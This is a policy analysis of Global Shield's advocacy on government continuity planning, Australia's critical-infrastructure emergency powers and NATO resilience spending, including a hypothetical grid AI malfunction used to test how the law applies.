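A priority order needs an official with the authority to sign it and an office that can still send it. HSToday's *Preparing for a Bad Day* explains that continuity planning covers both the operations of individual agencies and continuity of government, the wider effort within each branch to preserve constitutional government.

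To plan for continuity, an agency first lists the functions it cannot suspend. It then names successors for its senior officials, prepares a second site and copies of vital records, and practices using them. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3020.26* (2024) requires components to restore their essential functions within 12 hours.

Continuity plans can fail at the first step, which is identifying essential functions. GAO examined 34 plans for *Continuity of Operations* (2004) and found that the number of essential functions ranged from 3 to 399. Some agencies listed minor functions, while important programs such as Medicare, food stamps and border inspections were missing. These findings are more than twenty years old, but a useful review would look for the same problems. It would also need to consider different disasters separately, because a second site helps after a fire but much less in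 a pandemic that makes staff ill at both sites, and a nuclear war could destroy both.

Founders Pledge calls these plans outdated and credits Global Shield with helping to get Congress to mandate a review of them. It does not name a law, deadline or result for the review, so it is unclear which provision it means or whether the review is finished. The "mandate" could be a statute or an instruction in a committee report asking auditors to study the subject, which is much easier to obtain.

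The proposal to require continuity reviews predates Global Shield. In 2022, Carson and Rogers called these reviews a critical step and urged Congress to require them through the catastrophic risk bill, but the enacted version dropped the continuity report. If Founders Pledge is right, Global Shield helped revive a proposal that Congress had already considered. That would be an achievement for a small organization, though requiring a review does not guarantee better plans.

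Congress issued a similar mandate in its defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, with a disappointing result. The act told the president to develop a plan to maintain and restore the economy after a major disruption. The U.S. Code requires the plan to identify economic functions whose loss would cause catastrophic economic damage or widely endanger human life. According to *After the Attack* (Harvey and Montgomery, 2023), the administration replied that a separate plan might duplicate existing work. That objection has some merit, since the staff who write a new plan are often the ones who keep the old plans current, but it also gives an agency an easy way to avoid a difficult task.

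### The 2025 order against the all-hazards approach

The Trump administration has rejected the all-hazards approach. The White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), an executive order issued on March 18, gave the national security adviser 180 days to review infrastructure policy and recommend a "shift from an all-hazards approach to a risk-informed approach". A separate review of preparedness and response policy, due within 240 days, was also to recommend moving away from the all-hazards approach. The order also called for a review of continuity policy, including a memorandum that President Biden had issued the day before he left office. The president ordered that review, so it is not evidence for the congressional mandate that Founders Pledge describes.

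The order defines neither "all-hazards" nor "risk-informed". The terms are compatible in ordinary usage, because "all-hazards" describes which threats planners consider and "risk-informed" describes how they choose among them. The administration seems to mean that officials should stop preparing a little for everything and spend money where the measured risk is highest. It also wants states, local governments and individuals to do more of the work, arguing that they know their own needs best. The order criticizes federal planning for its overlapping lists of "functions", a complaint that seems to have some basis, given GAO's count of 3 to 399.

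Part of the order is close to what Global Shield wants. It calls for a National Risk Register that quantifies risks to infrastructure and the people who use it, informs federal budget priorities, and is updated at least every four years. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, by contrast, has a ten-year cycle and no link to the budget. But the register covers only "natural and malign" risks, which excludes accidental laboratory releases and unintended AI failures unless officials read the phrase broadly. The requirement to quantify risks is a bigger obstacle for AI. RAND's researchers could not quantify AI risk, so officials who base budgets on the register could neglect it.

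Shifting work to the states raises a different problem, because a state can build flood defenses but cannot track asteroids or replace a national supply of transformers. Within days of the order, emergency manager Michael Prasad argued in *Resilience EO*, a discussion among members of his profession, that the model could not deal with global catastrophic risks (Prasad 2025). Officials have also told GAO that capabilities vary widely among states and localities, and that rural areas can struggle even in a well-resourced state.

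The preparedness review was supposed to draw on the findings of a council examining FEMA, but the council released its final report on May 7, 2026, according to ProgramBusiness' *FEMA Review Council Releases Final Report on Agency Reforms* (2026), almost six months after the review was due. The review therefore either ran late or went ahead without the council's final conclusions. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the Secretary of Homeland Security's duties under the catastrophic risk law remain in force whatever the reviews recommend.

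Global Shield does not seem to have responded publicly to the order. Brown did not mention it when he testified two months after President Trump signed it, though he described the Defense Production Act as a foundation of preparedness for "all threats". A group that needs votes from both parties has good reason to avoid a public argument with the White House over a phrase, particularly when it could support the risk register and ask for the register to be broader.

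## Infrastructure powers in Australia and resilience commitments in NATO

Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, an Australian minister can order a power company or a hospital to take action in an emergency, and can sometimes send government specialists into its computer systems. Global Shield Australia made these powers the main subject of its August 29, 2025 submission on Horizon 2, the 2026–2028 stage of the national cyber security strategy. The group supports the powers but says government and industry do not understand well enough when and how ministers would use them.

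### The last resort powers

Part 3A of the Act contains the "last resort" powers. The Minister for Home Affairs can use them when a serious incident has affected, or is likely to affect, critical infrastructure and there is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defense or national security. The minister must also be satisfied that no existing federal or state regulatory system offers a practical and effective response.

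The minister can then demand information from a company. If the company is unwilling or unable to resolve the incident, the minister can direct it to take a particular step, such as disconnecting a system. The minister's strongest power is to ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, to intervene in the company's systems. The prime minister and the defense minister must both agree, and the directorate can intervene only in a serious cyber security incident. Information demands and directions were also limited to serious cyber security incidents until 2024, when Parliament extended them to all kinds of incidents.

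Two other parts of the Act apply earlier. Part 3 lets the minister direct certain operators to take or refrain from an action when their conduct might harm security. Part 2A lets the government order an operator to fix serious deficiencies in the risk management program that the Act requires many operators to keep.

### An AI failure in the power grid

Suppose an electricity distributor uses an AI agent to switch lines and balance the load across a large city. During a heatwave, the agent misjudges demand and cuts off one district after another. Nobody has hacked it, but the engineers don't know that yet.

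The distributor first has to decide whether to report a "cyber security incident", which the Act defines as involving unauthorized access, modification or impairment. The distributor had authorized the agent, however. *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026), a Department of Home Affairs paper on reforming the law, acknowledges that it may be unclear whether an incident like this involves unauthorized conduct. The government might therefore learn of the failure late.

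The minister could still order the distributor to switch the agent off and run the network by hand, because directions now cover every hazard. Someone would first have to judge whether the blackout was serious enough and whether energy regulators could handle it under their own powers. A week without power across the city would qualify, unlike a blackout in one district. The decision would be harder an hour into a blackout, with three districts without power and no agreement on the cause. Global Shield Australia wants guidance for such cases, with scenarios that show when and how the government might act.

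If the engineers could not regain control, the minister might want help from the Signals Directorate. The directorate can intervene only in a cyber incident, so officials would have to decide during the blackout whether an authorized agent had done something unauthorized.

Acting before the blackout would be harder still. Even if researchers had shown a week earlier that the model behind the agent fails in extreme heat, the minister could use Part 3A only if an incident were imminent. Part 3 covers less immediate risks, but it requires an adverse assessment of the operator from the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, which usually deals with spies and saboteurs rather than honest companies with unreliable software. Global Shield Australia calls early use of the powers complex and politically sensitive. It wants the government to write criteria, thresholds and decision procedures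 in advance, because a crisis caused by AI may move too fast for ministers to work them out at the time.

Companies have complained about the same uncertainty for years. Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Consultation on the Independent Review* (2025), a follow-up from December, quotes the water industry asking in 2020 for clearer triggers, and the security company Exabeam reporting in 2025 that the thresholds for intervention were less clear than the powers themselves. The government had issued some guidance by then, so what companies lacked was mainly thresholds and examples. If exact thresholds were published, however, an attacker could try to stay just below them, so the group proposes a classified framework and a public version with general criteria.

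### General requests and AI requests

Eight of the August submission's twelve recommendations would help with almost any hazard. They include publishing criteria for the last-resort powers, planning to use them before as well as after an incident, and testing them in joint exercises with industry. The group also wants a review of how federal, state and local emergency powers fit together. It recommends adding catastrophic scenarios to the annual infrastructure risk review that the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, part of Home Affairs, publishes for operators.

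A ninth recommendation is the national cyber risk assessment with an unclassified summary. The assessment would cover an AI-driven attack but not a flood. Two more recommendations combine AI with other risks. One is guidance for operators on catastrophic and AI threats, and the other is a common method for mapping cyber and AI supply chains.

Only one recommendation, government support for a domestic industry that certifies AI systems, is specific to AI. The government could help pay for pilot projects and recognize certificates when it checks operators' compliance. The group argues that Australia will probably import its advanced models and would otherwise depend on foreign regulators or the developers' own assurances. However, local testers would need access to the models, which foreign developers could refuse.

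The group therefore uses mostly AI risks to argue for tools that are largely general. This is sensible advocacy, because AI gives officials a reason to act now, and a well-rehearsed chain of command would also help in a cyclone. But most of the general tools help just before or after something goes wrong. Certification is the request most directly aimed at keeping a faulty AI system out of the grid, which fits the pattern that prevention is specific to each hazard.

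By December, Global Shield Australia's requests were more specific. Three of the eight recommendations in its second submission concern AI alone. One would bring data centres that train or run the most advanced models under the Act, which covers a data centre only if it wholly or primarily serves government or other critical infrastructure and handles data critical to their business. The group gives the example of a Sydney data centre that trains a model later used to help run the grid, hospitals and fraud detection. During training the centre's main customer is the AI developer, and afterwards its users are too varied to meet the test, so the Act might never apply to it.

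The other two would require operators of such centres to plan for hazards like losing control of a model, and would prepare the law to cover the models themselves once society depends on them. These proposals would regulate AI, even though they amend a general infrastructure law, and they move the group closer to specializing in one hazard.

### The missing national risk assessment

Australia has no public national risk assessment like Britain's. The Act makes each operator assess its own assets but does not require anyone to assess what would happen if electricity, telecommunications and payments failed together. In August, Global Shield Australia proposed using the annual infrastructure review to make up for part of the missing national assessment. That review ranks some risks by plausibility and damage, but no law requires it.

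The December submission includes the text of a new section of the Act, which would require the Secretary of Home Affairs, the department's most senior civil servant, to prepare a National Critical Infrastructure Risk Assessment at least every three years. The assessment would estimate the likelihood and impact of each material hazard and examine how failures could spread between sectors. The minister would have to put it, or a declassified version, before Parliament within 15 sitting days of receiving it. Three years is a much better interval for AI than the ten-year interval in the American law.

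This is the closest the Australian submissions come to proposing a designated official. The Secretary would be responsible for the assessment but not for reducing the risks it describes, and the draft gives the Secretary no new authority over other departments. The assessment is also limited to infrastructure, so it would deal mainly with the services a pandemic disrupted rather than the deaths it caused.

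### What the government has done

Cyber security minister Tony Burke announced the Horizon 2 plan on June 11, 2026. In *Securing Our Future*, Burke promised an additional 89.3 million Australian dollars over four years and a larger program of national exercises. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Horizon 2 Action Plan* (2026), officials will also assess whether existing crisis arrangements and the legislation behind them are suitable for a major AI incident.

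Both measures are close to what Global Shield Australia requested. But the exercises are about cyber security, and the plan's description of them does not mention the last resort powers. The plan's chapters on critical infrastructure and threat sharing contain neither criteria for those powers nor a national cyber risk assessment.

The government had also commissioned the cyber security researcher Jill Slay to review the Act. In *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, Slay (2026) supported giving ministers earlier powers to intervene and told the department to examine the effects of AI. She also wanted the rules for "systems of national significance", the assets the government considers most important, to cover all hazards. The government accepted her six recommendations in principle, but a national risk assessment was not among them.

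Ministers have since moved toward acting earlier. The Department of Home Affairs' *Public Consultation Paper SOCI Act Ministerial Directions Reforms* proposed changes to the Part 3 power, including new restrictions on high-risk vendors and larger penalties. The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD 2026) accepted directions as a last resort in exceptional cases, but argued that the department had not made the case for expanding "unfettered Ministerial powers". The objection is fair, because a power to act before any harm has happened is easier to misuse. Published criteria of the kind Global Shield wants would limit ministers as well as inform companies.

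The department's July 2026 paper would partly resolve the grid example by extending the definition of a cyber incident to cover cases where an authorized AI system causes cyber-related harm after being compromised or while "materially uncontrolled". The definition would still exclude ordinary "model errors", and engineers might not be able to tell during a blackout whether they are dealing with a model error or a cyber incident.

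The same paper proposes replacing the cyber response plans for systems of national significance with broader plans for keeping services running and restoring them. Global Shield Australia had asked for something similar in December. The paper also proposes letting the Department of Home Affairs require assessments of these systems' vulnerability to natural, physical and supply-chain hazards.

Only part of this program has become law. Stronger rules for operators' risk management programs have taken effect, according to *Security of Critical Infrastructure*, a summary by the law firm Corrs. As proposed, the rules included mapping supply chain weaknesses, which overlaps with a request in the August submission. Consultation on the July paper closed at the end of that month, and no amending bill seems to have reached Parliament by December 2026.

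It is hard to know how much of this Global Shield Australia influenced. Slay received 50 public submissions and lists 14 that supported extending the Act to AI, drones, satellites and similar technologies. The government would probably have acted on AI anyway. It has not yet granted the group's more distinctive requests, which were for a statutory risk assessment and a public framework for the last resort powers.

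### Why all-hazards bodies plan for fires and floods

The Strategist's *Burying its head in the sand, Australia is worryingly complacent* (2025) supports Leong's complaint about Australian agencies' focus on natural hazards. It describes the government's emergency plans as siloed and focused on everyday emergencies, and reports that 98 percent of the 24.5 billion dollars in federal disaster funding between 2005 and 2022 went to recovery and relief. That figure concerns when the government spends rather than which hazards it plans for, but similar incentives probably affect both. Fires and floods come every year, their damage is visible, and officials have decades of records to plan from.

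Infrastructure regulation has come to focus heavily on cyber security, which Slay found came at the expense of physical security, staff vetting and supply chains. Emergency managers seem to keep to natural disasters, and the infrastructure regulator to cyber security, because those are the subjects their staff know. Neither has much reason to study volcanic winters or uncontrollable AI systems.

Telling officials to consider all hazards does not prevent this, and Global Shield Australia's own draft section has the same weakness. The organisation's recommendation refers to catastrophic threats, but the draft section does not use the word "catastrophic". It covers hazards that pose a "material risk" and would "significantly disrupt" services, so a department could comply with a thorough report on bushfires, floods and ransomware.

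Naming the less familiar hazards in the law, as the American act does, would make them harder to leave out. The draft lets the government prescribe further contents by regulation, so ministers could add such a list later and keep it current. Even with a list, officials can still write only a few thin pages on each hazard. Requiring a worst-case scenario for each hazard, and an exercise on at least one unfamiliar hazard in every cycle, would probably do more, because officials who rehearse an AI failure soon find that their flood plan doesn't help much. They would also need money for specialists, because otherwise the same emergency managers would write the new scenarios.

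### NATO's resilience commitments

Global Shield faces a different difficulty in its work on NATO, because the alliance's members cannot give one another orders. They promise in Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty to maintain and develop their "individual and collective capacity to resist armed attack". NATO treats resilience as both a national responsibility and a collective commitment, and expects each member to prepare for the full range of crises it foresees.

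In 2016 NATO members agreed on seven baseline requirements for civil preparedness, covering continuity of government, energy, food and water, communications, transport, mass casualties and uncontrolled movements of people. The requirements mainly concern war, but a country that can keep water flowing and treat thousands of casualties is also better prepared for an earthquake. Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty sets no minimum for any of them and no penalty for falling short.

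NATO members added a spending target to their resilience commitments at the 2025 summit in The Hague, where they agreed to raise defense and security spending to 5 percent of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5 percent of GDP is for core defense, and up to 1.5 percent may cover infrastructure, networks, civil preparedness, innovation and the defense industry. A country with a $1 trillion economy could therefore report $15 billion in the second category whether it spent the money on hospital generators or on expanding an ammunition factory.

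Jobe Solomon, Global Shield's director of NATO policy, gave his personal views on this problem in *From Tehran to Brussels*, a RUSI commentary written before the Ankara summit of July 2026. He wants NATO to publish a definition of what counts toward the 1.5 percent. He notes that some members counted border security and military pensions toward an earlier spending target, and Sweden's defense minister has indicated that the country might count its military aid to Ukraine as resilience. He also wants NATO to reserve part of its innovation funding for resilience projects.

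Solomon's most important proposal is to direct national spending toward the seven requirements through guidance modeled on NATO's targets for military capabilities. A government would then have to show what its spending had achieved, for example how long its hospitals could run without outside power. This would make the commitments measurable, but not enforceable like a law. NATO reviews each member's progress on its military targets, but a government that misses them faces little more than pressure from its allies.

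*Strengthening Resilience Across NATO* (2026), published in July by the Berlin think tank GPPi, also calls for clear criteria for the 1.5 percent and measurable resilience profiles. A week later, four European associations of telecommunications, water, electricity and hospital operators issued the *Joint Critical Infrastructure Statement on NATO Resilience* (Eurelectric, 2026), with Solomon as its contact. The statement reports that NATO members disclosed their resilience spending for the first time at Ankara, and warns that the investment must not become "an accounting exercise".

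The operators' support matters because they own or run much of what the money is supposed to protect. They also have an interest in governments spending more on their networks. Their statement is milder than Solomon's commentary and includes no request for a definition or targets. No government signed it, and no NATO member appears to have publicly adopted Solomon's proposals.
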